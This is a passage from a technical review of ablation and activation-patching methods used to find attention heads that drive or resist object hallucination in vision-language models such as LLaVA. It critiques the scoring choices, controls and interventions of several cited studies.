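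Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input, chosen at random. A researcher can process a batch of inputs together and shift the stored outputs along by one, as *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) did with batches of 25. Because the head produced these values on real inputs, later layers are less likely to receive values unlike any that occurred in training. However, the replacement also carries information about the other input. If it comes from a photograph of a horse, it may make "horse" more likely, which by itself would lower the probability of "chair".

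Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two ways in which a replacement can harm a prediction. It deletes information the head was carrying about the input, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only deletion reflects what the head contributed. To keep spoofing small, they choose the constant that changes the model's predictions least:

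$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X; a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(X; a)$ is its prediction with the head's output set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. The constant has no closed form, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

They also prove that no replacement unrelated to the input can give a smaller average loss than the optimal constant. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random draw from a set of values. The expected loss from a random draw is the average of the losses from the individual values, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them, and by definition no constant gives a smaller loss than the optimal one. Any additional loss from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

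When GPT-2 small processed sentences with two names, the loss from optimal ablation for the median component was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of that from resample ablation and 33% of that from mean ablation. Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from substituting activity from a closely matched sentence. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

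Optimal ablation has two limitations for work on hallucination. Li and Janson's loss measures any departure from the original prediction, so it cannot separate heads that drive a hallucination from heads that resist it. A researcher could solve this by keeping the optimal constant but scoring its effect with the logit difference. The second limitation is harder to avoid. If a head raises the logit for "chair" by the same amount on every image, the optimal constant can do the same, and the head will appear unimportant. Zero ablation would show a larger effect, which Li and Janson would classify as spoofing, but that constant increase may be what causes the error.

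| Method | What replaces the head's output | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Zero is a neutral value for later layers |
| Mean | The head's average over a reference set | The constant part of the output is irrelevant to the error |
| Resample | The head's output on another input | The other input's content does not bias the result |
| Optimal | The constant that changes predictions least | Anything a constant can supply is irrelevant to the error |

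The choice of replacement value matters more in some experiments than in others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that were important for mathematics. On two sets of mathematics problems, mean ablation reduced performance by about nine tenths as much as zero ablation. *Through the Looking Glass* found a difference of seven points between zero, mean and resample ablation when testing whether a set of components was necessary for a prediction. The difference was much larger when it tested whether the same components were sufficient by leaving only them intact. The prediction then survived in 33% of cases when the other components were set to zero and in 3% when they were given resampled values. A one-head screen tests necessity, so the choice should affect it less, but repeating the screen with a second kind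 of replacement is an easy precaution.

### Yang and colleagues' contrastive score

Yang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe 1,500 photographs from COCO's training set in detail. They marked each object in the captions as hallucinated or truthful according to the image labels. In an earlier test, removing whole attention modules had affected hallucinated words more than removing MLPs, so they went on to screen the heads, using zero ablation. For a head $h$ and a caption $y$ of $T$ tokens, the influence score is

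$$I_h = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[y_t\ \text{hallucinated}]\,\Big(P_M(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}) - P_{M\setminus h}(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $v$ is the image, $x$ the request, $y_{<t}$ the caption before token $t$, and $m$ the number of hallucinated words. $P_M$ is the probability from the intact model and $P_{M \setminus h}$ the probability with the head at zero. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one for hallucinated words and zero for all others.

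To discount heads that the model needs for any noun, Yang and colleagues calculated the same quantity for truthful object words and subtracted it:

$$I_{h,\,\text{contrastive}} = I_{h,\,\text{hallucinated}} - I_{h,\,\text{truthful}}$$

The table shows both scores for three invented heads. In each case, the intact model gives the hallucinated word a probability of 0.30 and the truthful word 0.60.

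| Invented head | Hallucinated word after removal | Truthful word after removal | Influence score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Q | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Removing head P lowers the hallucinated word's probability by 0.08 and the truthful word's by only 0.01, which gives a contrastive score of 0.07. Head Q has the highest influence score, but removing it lowers both words' probabilities equally, so its contrastive score is correctly zero. Removing head R has no effect on the hallucinated word but makes the truthful word more likely, so R gets the same contrastive score as P. Because the subtraction can't distinguish these two cases, anyone using the contrastive score should report its two parts separately.

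Another weakness is that the contrastive score measures effects in probabilities. Suppose that removing a head lowers the logit of every object word by 0.4, and that the model originally gave a hallucinated word a probability of 0.30 and a truthful word 0.95. The hallucinated word falls to 0.22 but the truthful one only to 0.93, because a probability near 1 barely moves when its logit changes. The score is then about 0.05, even though the head affected both logits equally. If LLaVA is generally less sure of its hallucinated words than of its truthful ones, which seems likely, the ranking will favour heads that support object words of any kind. Using log-probabilities does not help, since in this example they fall by 0.30 for the hallucinated word and only 0.02 for the truthful one. Comparing the effects in log-odds, or matching hallucinated and truthful words on their initial probability,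 would remove the problem.

The real scores were far smaller than the invented ones. Yang and colleagues' map of the 1,024 heads ranges from −0.01 to 0.01, so removing even a prominent head changed the average probability of hallucinated words by roughly one percentage point more than that of truthful words. They called the highest-scoring heads "hallucination heads" and the lowest-scoring ones "non-hallucination heads". The top 20 of each were mostly in the middle and later layers. A head can score low because it supports truthful words and has no effect on hallucinated ones, so a low score does not show that the head resists hallucination.

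### How reliable the ranking is

To test whether the subtraction helped, Yang and colleagues selected 20 heads with each score and limited how much those heads attended to text while the model wrote new captions. CHAIR-S fell from 51.8% without intervention to 41.8% with heads from the plain influence score and 29.6% with heads from the contrastive score. With 500 captions in each condition, this 12-point gap is well beyond what chance would produce. CHAIR-I fell from 13.3% to 11.0% and 8.8% respectively, although the paper's main results give 8.0% for the contrastive heads. This comparison is the best evidence that the contrastive score identifies something specific to hallucination.

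They also checked whether the ranking depended on their technical choices. Across the heads, the rank correlation was 0.96 between zero and mean ablation, and the correlation between probability and log-probability was 0.89. The agreement between zero and mean ablation seems surprising, because Li and Janson found that zero ablation gave a noticeably different ranking. The contrastive score may explain part of the agreement, since it subtracts the effect on truthful words from the effect on hallucinated ones. If inserting a zero disturbs both by a similar amount, the subtraction cancels the disturbance.

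Yang and colleagues conclude that 500 samples are enough because the rankings from 500 and 1,000 samples have a correlation of 0.93. This is weaker evidence if the 500 samples were among the 1,000, as the design suggests. An average over 1,000 samples and an average over 500 of them have a correlation of about 0.71 even when every score is pure noise. Under the simplest assumptions (independent samples and equal noise for every head), 0.93 would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.73 between two separate sets of 500. The rankings would still reflect real differences between heads, but which heads make the top 20 could vary considerably. Comparing the top 20 from two separate halves of the data would show how much they vary, which a correlation over all 1,024 heads does not.

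### What the selected heads attend to

Yang and colleagues next added up each head's attention weights on visual tokens and on text (the request and the caption so far). They left out the system prompt at the start of the input because heads often place attention there that has no particular meaning. Hallucination heads put 4.75 times as much attention on text as on the image, while for other heads the two amounts differed by a factor of only 1.35.

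Not every head that attends mostly to text is a hallucination head. Head 4 in layer 31 attends mostly to text, but removing it has no particular effect on hallucinated words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this head helps keep the writing fluent.

They then checked whether the preference came from Vicuna, the language model from which LLaVA-1.5-7B was built. Vicuna cannot read images, so they gave it the same question and caption with a placeholder for the image, and compared the two models' attention between the words of the caption. The cosine similarity between the models' attention patterns was 0.84 for the top hallucination head and 0.63 for the top non-hallucination head.

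Yang and colleagues also repeated LLaVA's instruction tuning, the stage in which the model learns to follow requests about images, and tracked how far each head's attention moved from its starting point. The top three hallucination heads changed noticeably more slowly than the top three non-hallucination heads. The researchers called the hallucination heads "lazy" and proposed that these heads had kept the language model's tendency to predict a word from the preceding words.

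The explanation is plausible, and it fits Rohrbach and colleagues' finding that captioning models that hallucinate more make errors more like those of a text-only model. The three observations may not be independent, though. A head must change its attention during tuning to learn to attend to images, so heads that still attend mostly to text will tend to be the ones that changed least. The comparison of training histories also covers only six heads, and it doesn't establish whether slow change caused these heads to promote false objects or only accompanied it.

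### Masking text attention and fine-tuning the heads

If the heads cause hallucination by relying on text, weakening their attention to text should reduce hallucination. Yang and colleagues tested this on 500 photographs from COCO's validation set. Scaling down the selected heads' attention to text lowered the hallucination rate, and doing this to random heads did not have the same benefit. Scaling up the heads' attention to the image, by factors of up to 3.5, had no effect.

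To explain why more attention to the image did not help, they suggest that text vectors contain directions that image vectors cannot represent. As evidence, they give two figures for how the vectors project onto each other, 3,636 for image onto text and 15,689 for text onto image. However, their formula measures the size of the projected vectors rather than the part the projection misses. The figures therefore depend on the lengths of the original vectors and don't establish the explanation.

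Removing all attention to text from the selected heads also made the captions worse on BLEU, a score for overlap with captions written by people. The first treatment, adaptive deactivation of hallucination heads (AD-HH), therefore sets a selected head's attention weights on text to zero only at steps of the caption where they add up to more than a threshold. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Yang and colleagues used 20 heads and a threshold of 0.4. They chose these settings by trying a range of values and do not report using a separate set of images to choose them.

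AD-HH reduced CHAIR-S from 51.8% to 29.6%, while BLEU barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8. Three people rated 500 captions from each version of the model on a scale of 1 to 5. The average score for avoiding hallucination rose from 3.25 to 3.87, while the average score for quality fell from 3.99 to 3.85. The method takes about as long as ordinary generation, but it needs the explicit attention weights, so it cannot use FlashAttention, a common technique that saves memory by never storing them.

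The second treatment, targeted fine-tuning of hallucination heads (TF-HH), avoids that restriction by changing the model itself. Yang and colleagues trained it to predict the next word as usual while penalising the selected heads for attending to text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\log P_M(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}) + \lambda \sum_{h \in S} \log A^{\text{text}}_h(v, x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

$S$ is the set of selected heads, $A^{\text{text}}_h$ is a head's total attention to text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They used 30 heads, set $\lambda$ to 2 and trained for 200 steps, which took less than 3% of the computation of the original instruction tuning. Training changed only the heads' query and key matrices, which determine where they attend, and the model's final output layer. When they also trained the value matrices, which determine what the heads copy, hallucination increased.

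TF-HH came with two useful controls.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.8% | 13.3% |
| All parameters fine-tuned | 56.3% | 15.6% |
| 30 random heads fine-tuned | 54.4% | 15.7% |
| 30 hallucination heads fine-tuned | 35.0% | 8.7% |

Additional training alone therefore did not reduce hallucination, and neither did training 30 random heads. But Yang and colleagues did not match the random heads to the selected ones by layer. The selected heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, so part of the difference could come from changing those layers rather than those particular heads.

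Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, used a stricter control on the same model. They shortlisted heads by how much their attention to the image dropped at hallucinated words, then added some candidates from outside the shortlist. They removed the candidates one at a time and kept the 32 whose removal changed the log-probability of the hallucinated words most. They then trained a small set of added weights on these heads, using human-written captions as good examples and the model's own hallucinated captions as bad ones. For the control, they did the same training on other heads, matching the number of heads in each layer.

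On 200 test images, CHAIR-S was 10.0% with the selected heads and 40.0% with the random heads, which did no better than the untreated model. This supports the selection of heads, but the size of the effect is doubtful because training the selected heads gave a CHAIR-S of 26.5% on the main test set of 400 images. The gap between the two results is too large to be sampling error.

The full treatment also penalized object words whenever the selected heads attended little to the image. It lowered CHAIR-S from 37.0% to 23.0% on the 400 images, but the average caption shrank from 61 words to 30, and the share of real objects that the captions mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. Shorter captions give the model fewer opportunities to make mistakes, and Sandhu and colleagues used short, human-written captions for training. With a limit of 64 tokens, CHAIR-S still fell from 28.0% to 21.5%, but the treated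 captions were still much shorter, at 28 words against 50 for the untreated ones.

The same concern applies to AD-HH. Yang and colleagues measured the quality of the captions but not how many real objects the captions mentioned. In one of their examples, the original caption places a bench behind a dog with a frisbee. The AD-HH caption omits the bench and the rest of the background.

### The screen and the treatment test different things

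It would be easy to read the success of AD-HH as proof that the screen was right about each head. However, the screen sets a head's entire output to zero, while the treatment removes only what the head takes from text. Before the output matrix, a head's output at one position is a weighted sum of values, which can be split by where the values come from:

$$a_h = \sum_{j \in \text{text}} \alpha_j v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_j v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{system}} \alpha_j v_j$$

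The influence score measures the combined effect of all three sums. AD-HH removes only the first one, and only at steps where its weights exceed the threshold. Suppose a head copies a misread shape from the visual tokens and so makes "cup" more likely in a picture without a cup. The head will get a high influence score, but masking its attention to text will not correct the error.

The treatment therefore tests a narrower claim than the screen does, that the text these heads attend to contributes to hallucination. The fall in CHAIR-S supports that claim for the 20 heads as a group, but it does not show that each head is responsible, because the treatment changes them all together. It also does not show that the information they take from the image is harmless.

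The screen holds the earlier words of the caption fixed, whereas under AD-HH each changed word alters the input for the words after it. A caption generated with AD-HH may therefore avoid mentioning a bench that isn't in the image either because the heads no longer promote "bench" or because the caption never starts describing the background.

Two further experiments would connect the screen to the treatment. One would repeat the screen while masking only each head's attention to text, to show how much of the head's score depends on text. The other would generate captions with the selected heads' full output set to zero. In the "full deactivation" condition that Yang and colleagues compare with AD-HH, they masked only the heads' attention to text, at every step, and left the rest of the heads' output intact.

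### What single removals miss

An important head can receive a low score in the screen if other heads have the same effect. Suppose two heads both promote "chair" and either one is enough to cause the error. Removing only one changes almost nothing, so both receive low scores, even though removing both would correct the error.

Studies of text models provide good evidence for this kind of redundancy. When Michel and colleagues removed all but the best head from one layer of BERT at a time, accuracy on a reading task never fell by more than one percentage point. A translation model was just as robust in most layers, but it lost almost 19 BLEU points when they did the same to its last encoder-decoder attention layer. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examined a small model in which several heads had learned to copy from earlier examples. Removing the strongest head lowered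 accuracy by 1%, and removing any other had virtually no effect. With every other head in the layer disabled, the strongest still gave about 98% accuracy.

Some heads change what they do when another is removed. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name into the answer only after the heads that normally do so are disabled. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same behaviour in whole attention layers, where removing one makes another compensate. This occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation.

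*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much the rest of a model compensates when one head is removed. It compared the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit under resample ablation. In Pythia-1B, a small language model, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution for many heads in the later layers, but the repair was incomplete, so removing such a head still had a small but noticeable effect. The screen will therefore tend to underestimate later heads rather than miss them entirely. This matters for hallucination because many of the heads that Yang and colleagues selected are in those layers.

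Kim and colleagues encountered the problem in vision-language models while studying how information about the main object's name moves from the image to the answer. They blocked one head at a time from using the image by replacing the keys and values of the visual tokens with averages. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference.

They therefore disabled many heads at once, in different combinations, and used linear regression to estimate each head's share:

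$$\hat{\pi}(\mathbf{s}) = \mathbf{s}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\theta} + b$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{s}$ is 1 if a head is intact and 0 if it is disabled. The predicted logit $\hat{\pi}$ is scaled to be 0 when all heads are disabled and 1 when none are, and $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ contains the heads' estimated contributions. In all ten models tested, the regression explained more than 77% of the variation in the logit on average. Recovering 80% of the normal logit required restoring fewer heads when they were ranked by these estimated contributions than when they were ranked by single removals.

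Kim and colleagues also started from the intact model and disabled the highest-ranked heads first. They had to disable considerably more heads to bring the logit below 20% of its normal value than they had needed to recover 80% of it, and the gap grew with model size. A small group of heads was thus enough to name the object, but other heads could do much of the same work when that group was disabled. These were correct answers, so the redundancy may differ for hallucinated ones. The same regression could test this, using the logit of the false word minus that of the true word as the outcome.

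## Patching a head's activity from one run into another

Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output from a second input that differs in one respect, such as a false word in the prompt. If the answer changes, the head's response to that difference caused the change. Unlike removing the head, patching can therefore show which part of the input acts through it.

### Three runs and two directions

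The procedure takes three runs of the model. For a picture of a dog, they could be:

1. The clean run. The model reads "Describe the animal in the image", and the researcher stores the output of every head.
2. The corrupted run. The model reads "Describe the cat in the image" with the same picture, and the researcher records how strongly it favours "cat" over "dog".
3. The patched run. The model reads the false prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one head's output with the stored value from the clean run. Everything after that head runs as usual.

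Repeating the third run for every head gives a ranking.

The patch can also go from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call patching clean activity into the corrupted run denoising. They warn that the two are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether restoring one component's clean activity is sufficient to repair the answer, while noising tests whether that activity is necessary to keep the answer right.

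They explain the difference with logic gates, and the same reasoning applies to hallucination. Suppose two heads copy "cat" from the prompt to the answer. If either head alone can cause the error, restoring one changes nothing, because the other still copies the word. If the error requires both heads, restoring either one repairs the answer.

| How the two heads cause the error | Restore clean activity in one head | Insert false-prompt activity in one head |
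|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | The error remains | The error appears |
| The error needs both heads | The error disappears | The answer stays correct |

A search that only restores clean activity can miss redundant heads, as can one that removes heads one at a time. Screening in both directions takes roughly twice the computation but finds heads that one direction alone would miss.

Restoring activity also makes a late component appear responsible for work done earlier in the network. In a hypothetical example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron repairs the answer, because its value from the clean run already reflects what the head did. Restoring only the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. By contrast,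 inserting corrupted activity into any one of the head, the neuron or the two word vectors breaks the answer. So a head that repairs a false answer on its own may be only the last step in a longer computation.

### Which positions to patch

As with ablation, the researcher must decide at which positions to replace the head's output. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, show how much this can matter. They ran models on pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue banana, and replaced the whole vectors at a single layer with those from a run on an ordinary yellow banana. The layer was near the depth where the logit of the pictured colour overtakes that of the usual colour. Patching only the last position switched the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 0–1% of cases, while patching all positions did so in 60–84%, depending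 on the model.

The second figure is less informative than it looks, because once every position has its vector from the yellow-banana run, all later layers repeat that run's computation and the model's next word is the same whichever layer the researcher chose. Comparing types of token is more useful. Patching only the visual tokens reproduced 97–101% of the switches in the LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, 81% in InternVL2 and 70% in Qwen2-VL. Patching only the text switched at most 2% of answers. At the layers tested, most of the information about colour was therefore still at the visual tokens and had not yet reached the last position.

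This pattern should not hold when the runs differ in their prompts. If both runs use the same picture and it comes before the question, the visual tokens cannot attend to the question, so their vectors are identical in both runs and patching them does nothing. The runs first diverge at the word that changed.

### The share of the total effect

An invented example shows how to calculate a share from the three runs. The score is the log-odds of "cat" against "dog", which here equals the logit difference.

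| Run | Prompt | Activity of the head | Log-odds of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Neutral | From the neutral prompt | −1.95 |
| Corrupted | False | From the false prompt | 1.10 |
| Patched | False | From the neutral prompt | 0.13 |

The false prompt raises the log-odds by 1.10 − (−1.95) = 3.05, which is the total effect. Restoring the head lowers them by 1.10 − 0.13 = 0.97, so

$$\text{share} = \frac{1.10 - 0.13}{1.10 - (-1.95)} = \frac{0.97}{3.05} \approx 32\%$$

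The head accounts for about a third of the false prompt's effect. But the patched model still gives "cat" a slightly higher score, so a count of hallucinated answers would show no change.

This is the indirect effect measured from the false-prompt run. Suppose inserting the head's false-prompt activity into the clean run raised the log-odds only from −1.95 to −1.64. The share in that direction would be 0.31/3.05, or 10%. The two directions give different shares when components interact, so a reported share should come with its direction.

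Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this score can give a false positive. In the corrupted run the wrong answer is already likely, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately will lower that answer's probability and bring the log-odds closer to zero. Suppose "cat" starts at a probability of 0.66 and "dog" at 0.22. A patch that changes them to 0.49 and 0.43 has shifted the model towards the right animal. If they change to 0.24 and 0.21 instead, most of the probability has moved to unrelated words and "dog" is no more likely than before. Both patches give log-odds of 0.13 and a share of 32%. The individual probabilities distinguish the two cases, and recording them takes no extra work. In this example, damage that merely evens out the two answers cannot take the log-odds below zero, so it can explain a share of at most 1.10/3.05, or 36%.

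### Negative shares and sums

Patching another head's neutral activity into the false-prompt run might raise the log-odds of "cat" from 1.10 to 1.40. That head's share is (1.10 − 1.40)/3.05, or about −10%. The share is negative because the head's activity under the false prompt was lowering the log-odds, and the patch removed that effect.

The sign of a head's measured effect depends on the comparison run. For example, a head might add 0.8 to the log-odds of "cat" under the neutral prompt and 0.5 under the false one. Patching in its neutral activity raises the log-odds by 0.3, so it counts as a resisting head. Setting its activity to zero would lower them by 0.5, so it would look like a driving head. A researcher who selects heads by patching and then removes them should expect the two methods to disagree on some heads.

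Shares need not add up to 100%. Suppose one head copies "cat" to the last position and a later head passes the signal on. Restoring either head removes the same 0.97, so each has a share of 32%, and adding them counts a single route twice. Adding shares can also undercount, because two heads that can each cause the whole error may both have a share of zero. MLPs carry part of the effect too, and if some shares are negative, the positive ones can total more than 100%. To measure how much a group of heads carries, the researcher has to patch the whole group at once.

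### The mediation fraction

Schaumlöffel and colleagues used a share of this kind to find the heads that LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 use to recognise an object and to give its position. Their source image contained the object, and their base image was the same photograph with the object painted out. For 50 such pairs, they copied one head's activity at all prompt tokens from the source run into the base run and calculated the mediation fraction:

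$$\mathrm{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{source}}}$$

$P$ is the perplexity of the correct answer. For a single token, this is one divided by the token's probability, so lower values are better. A fraction of 1 means the head closes the whole gap between the two images. For bounding boxes, $P$ excludes brackets and other fixed symbols, which the model predicts almost with certainty.

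This formula has the same form as the share above, but perplexity gives very different numbers. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.05 without the object, 0.10 after patching and 0.80 with the object. The perplexities are 20, 10 and 1.25, so the mediation fraction is 10/18.75, or 53%. With the negative log-probability in place of perplexity, the fraction is 25%, and with the probability itself it is 7%. Perplexity gives the most weight to improvements made while the answer is still very unlikely. Mediation fractions from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same score.

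In LLaVA, most heads with fractions clearly different from zero were in layers 11 to 16, and in InternVL the dominant heads were in layers 16 to 22. Recognition and localisation mostly relied on different heads, and the ten highest-scoring heads for each task had only one or two in common. Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model recognised the object in the original image and did not report it after it was removed. This excludes cases where the background alone leads a model to report an absent object, so the heads they found carry visual evidence but do not necessarily cause hallucination.

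They also found many heads with negative fractions, especially in InternVL, and suggested that these heads carry evidence or context that conflicts with the correct answer. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the same fraction from negative log-probabilities for questions about the relative positions of two objects. They also removed heads with negative fractions to test what these heads do in ordinary use. This led to gradual declines, which varied between models, whereas removing harmful heads should have improved the answers. The researchers concluded that a negative fraction can arise because one head's activity from the source image does not fit the other activity in the base run. A head needs a separate ablation test before anyone describes it as harmful.

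### Path patching

In ordinary activation patching, the new activity spreads through every later layer. The score therefore combines the head's direct effect on the answer with its indirect effect through later heads. Path patching separates these effects by letting the patch reach only chosen components.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the technique in their study of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Measuring the effect of one head, the sender, through a later component, the receiver, works roughly as follows:

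1. Run the model on both inputs and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original input with the sender's output from the other input. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, let the MLPs respond, and record what arrives at the receiver.
3. Run it on the original input once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it run normally.

If the receiver is the final logits, the second step already gives the result. Wang, Variengien and colleagues started with this case and found the three heads that copy the right name and the two that work against it. They then used the queries of the three name-copying heads as receivers and found four earlier heads that influence where those three attend.

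Path patching can also show whether a head affects the answer only through a later head, or directly, with the later head strengthening or weakening the signal. These two arrangements look alike under ordinary patching, but patching the direct route from the first head to the logits has an effect only in the second. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large parts of the network, then moving on to single components, and using path patching last to test how those components interact.

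Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the running sum. Written out in full, the input $x$ appears four times, once for each route to the output:

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

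If all four copies are the same, this is the ordinary network. To test the route through the first layer and then the second, the researcher changes only $x_3$. Pearl had defined the same quantity for causal models in general and called it a path-specific effect.

To test a claim that certain routes are responsible for a behaviour, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues leave the original input on those routes and put another input on all the rest. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same. They express the result as

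$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with the other routes replaced}}{\text{average change with all routes replaced}}$$

The proportion falls below zero if replacing some of the routes disturbs the output more than replacing all of them. This can happen when a claim includes a route that raises the score but leaves out another that normally counteracts it.

A well-known explanation describes how certain heads continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. In a test on a small model with two attention layers and sixteen heads, the routes named in this explanation accounted for 28.2% of those heads' effect. Adding short routes through other heads in the first layer raised this to 48.6%.

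This formula averages the absolute change on each input, whereas most head scores average the signed change. A head that raises the log-odds of a false answer by 1 on half of the images and lowers them by 1 on the other half has a signed average of zero. Reporting both averages shows whether a low signed average reflects a weak effect or opposite effects that cancel out.

### Driving and resisting heads under modality conflict

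Jiang and colleagues carried out the most direct study of heads that respond to a false prompt. They tested five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, LLaVA, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3. The test cases were MMMC's object conflicts, each with a neutral question about the same image. They measured what they call the hallucination advantage, the log-probability of the false object minus that of the true one:

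$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log p(y_{\text{false}} \mid x) - \log p(y_{\text{true}} \mid x)$$

The score of head $i$ in layer $l$ is the average drop in this advantage when the head receives its activity from the neutral question:

$$\bar{I}_{l,i} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{conflict}}) - \mathcal{L}\big(x_{\text{conflict}}^{(l,i)\,\leftarrow\,\text{neutral}}\big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over 256 training samples. As in the ablation screen, a positive score marks a driving head and a negative score marks a resisting head.

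Jiang and colleagues call this path patching, but their formula describes ordinary activation patching. It replaces one head's activity and runs the rest of the model normally, and the paper does not mention holding later heads at their original values. Each score therefore includes the head's effects through later heads. This is not a disadvantage when choosing heads to remove, because removing a head also has effects through later layers. However, the scores do not show which heads affect the answer directly, and adding them up can count the same path more than once.

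In all five models, both kinds of head were concentrated in the middle and later layers. The positive scores added up to 1.51 times the negative ones on average. The driving effect was also more spread out, with the five strongest driving heads accounting for 14.0% of all driving importance, compared with 27.2% of all resisting importance for the five strongest resisting heads. Jiang and colleagues conclude that this imbalance between broad driving influence and concentrated resistance biases the model towards the false premise.

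The ratio of 1.51 is weaker evidence for an imbalance than it appears, because comparing a misleading question with a neutral one almost guarantees some excess of driving over resisting influence. The false premise normally raises the hallucination advantage, so the total effect is positive. If the heads' effects are roughly additive, the positive scores must outweigh the negative ones unless the MLPs supply the difference. The percentages for the top five heads are shares of the summed scores, so they don't measure those heads' share of the total effect.

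The difference in concentration seems the more interesting finding, and it does not follow from the design in this way. As a rough estimate from the averages, if total resisting importance is set to 1, total driving importance is 1.51. The five strongest resisting heads then contribute about 0.27, and the five strongest driving heads contribute 14.0% of 1.51, or about 0.21. The strongest resisting heads would therefore outweigh the strongest driving heads, even though driving heads have more importance in total.

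Jiang and colleagues also repeated the ranking on two halves of the discovery samples. On average, the two rankings shared 79.6% of their top 30 driving heads and 64.7% of their top 30 resisting heads. Chance would produce an overlap of only a few per cent, but about ten of the 30 resisting heads still differed. Ranking the heads on all 256 samples should give a more stable result than using either half.

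### Removing the two groups

The patching scores come from a single forward pass before the model writes anything. To check them during generation, Jiang and colleagues set the selected heads to zero on 500 held-out cases and counted how often the written answer followed the false premise. In all five models, zeroing driving heads reduced hallucination and zeroing resisting heads increased it. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads barely changed the average rate over five draws. They used zero ablation because replacing the heads with their average activity made the generated text unstable.

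As in Yang and colleagues' control, the random heads were not matched to the selected ones by layer. But the driving and resisting heads were in broadly the same layers, and removing one group had the opposite effect to removing the other, which general damage to those layers would not explain.

When Jiang and colleagues removed the top 30 driving heads and the top 30 resisting heads together, the hallucination rate was between the rates for the two separate removals, and often close to or above the original rate. Equal numbers of driving and resisting heads therefore had effects of similar size, which fits the finding that the strongest resisting heads each have a large effect.

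### MACI

Driving heads may also help the model follow prompts that are true, so always removing them could harm ordinary answers. Jiang and colleagues therefore built MACI (modality-conflict-aware causal intervention), which removes the driving heads only when it detects a conflict.

The detector is a probe, here a logistic regression trained to recognise conflict from the average activity of 40 resisting heads at the last position of the prompt. If the probability of a conflict exceeds a threshold, MACI sets between 30 and 64 driving heads to zero, depending on the model. Driving heads detected conflict about as well, but MACI leaves the resisting heads untouched, so reading from them keeps the detector separate from the intervention. On object conflicts, the probe's AUROC (the chance that it scores a random case with a conflict above a random case without one) was 0.89 to 0.95. Jiang and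 colleagues set the threshold and the numbers of heads without using the test data.

The table gives results on the test set in per cent. Accuracy refers to the paired neutral questions.

| Model | Hallucination, original | Driving heads always removed | MACI | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.83 | 22.50 | 24.10 | 78.18 | 77.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.51 | 25.93 | 26.39 | 74.68 | 74.60 |
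| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.39 | 22.43 | 26.24 | 71.85 | 69.95 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.03 | 42.87 | 46.83 | 73.46 | 68.80 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.35 | 66.13 | 67.58 | 63.39 | 56.90 |

MACI achieved 75–93% of the reduction in hallucination that came from removing the heads on every prompt. It lowered the hallucination rate on LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 44.39% to 26.24%, while OPERA, the best of four existing methods, lowered it only to 40.91%. Accuracy fell only slightly for the two Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but it fell by 4.7 points on InternVL3-8B and 6.5 points on LLaVA-7B. With MACI, LLaVA-7B still followed the false premise in two thirds of cases.

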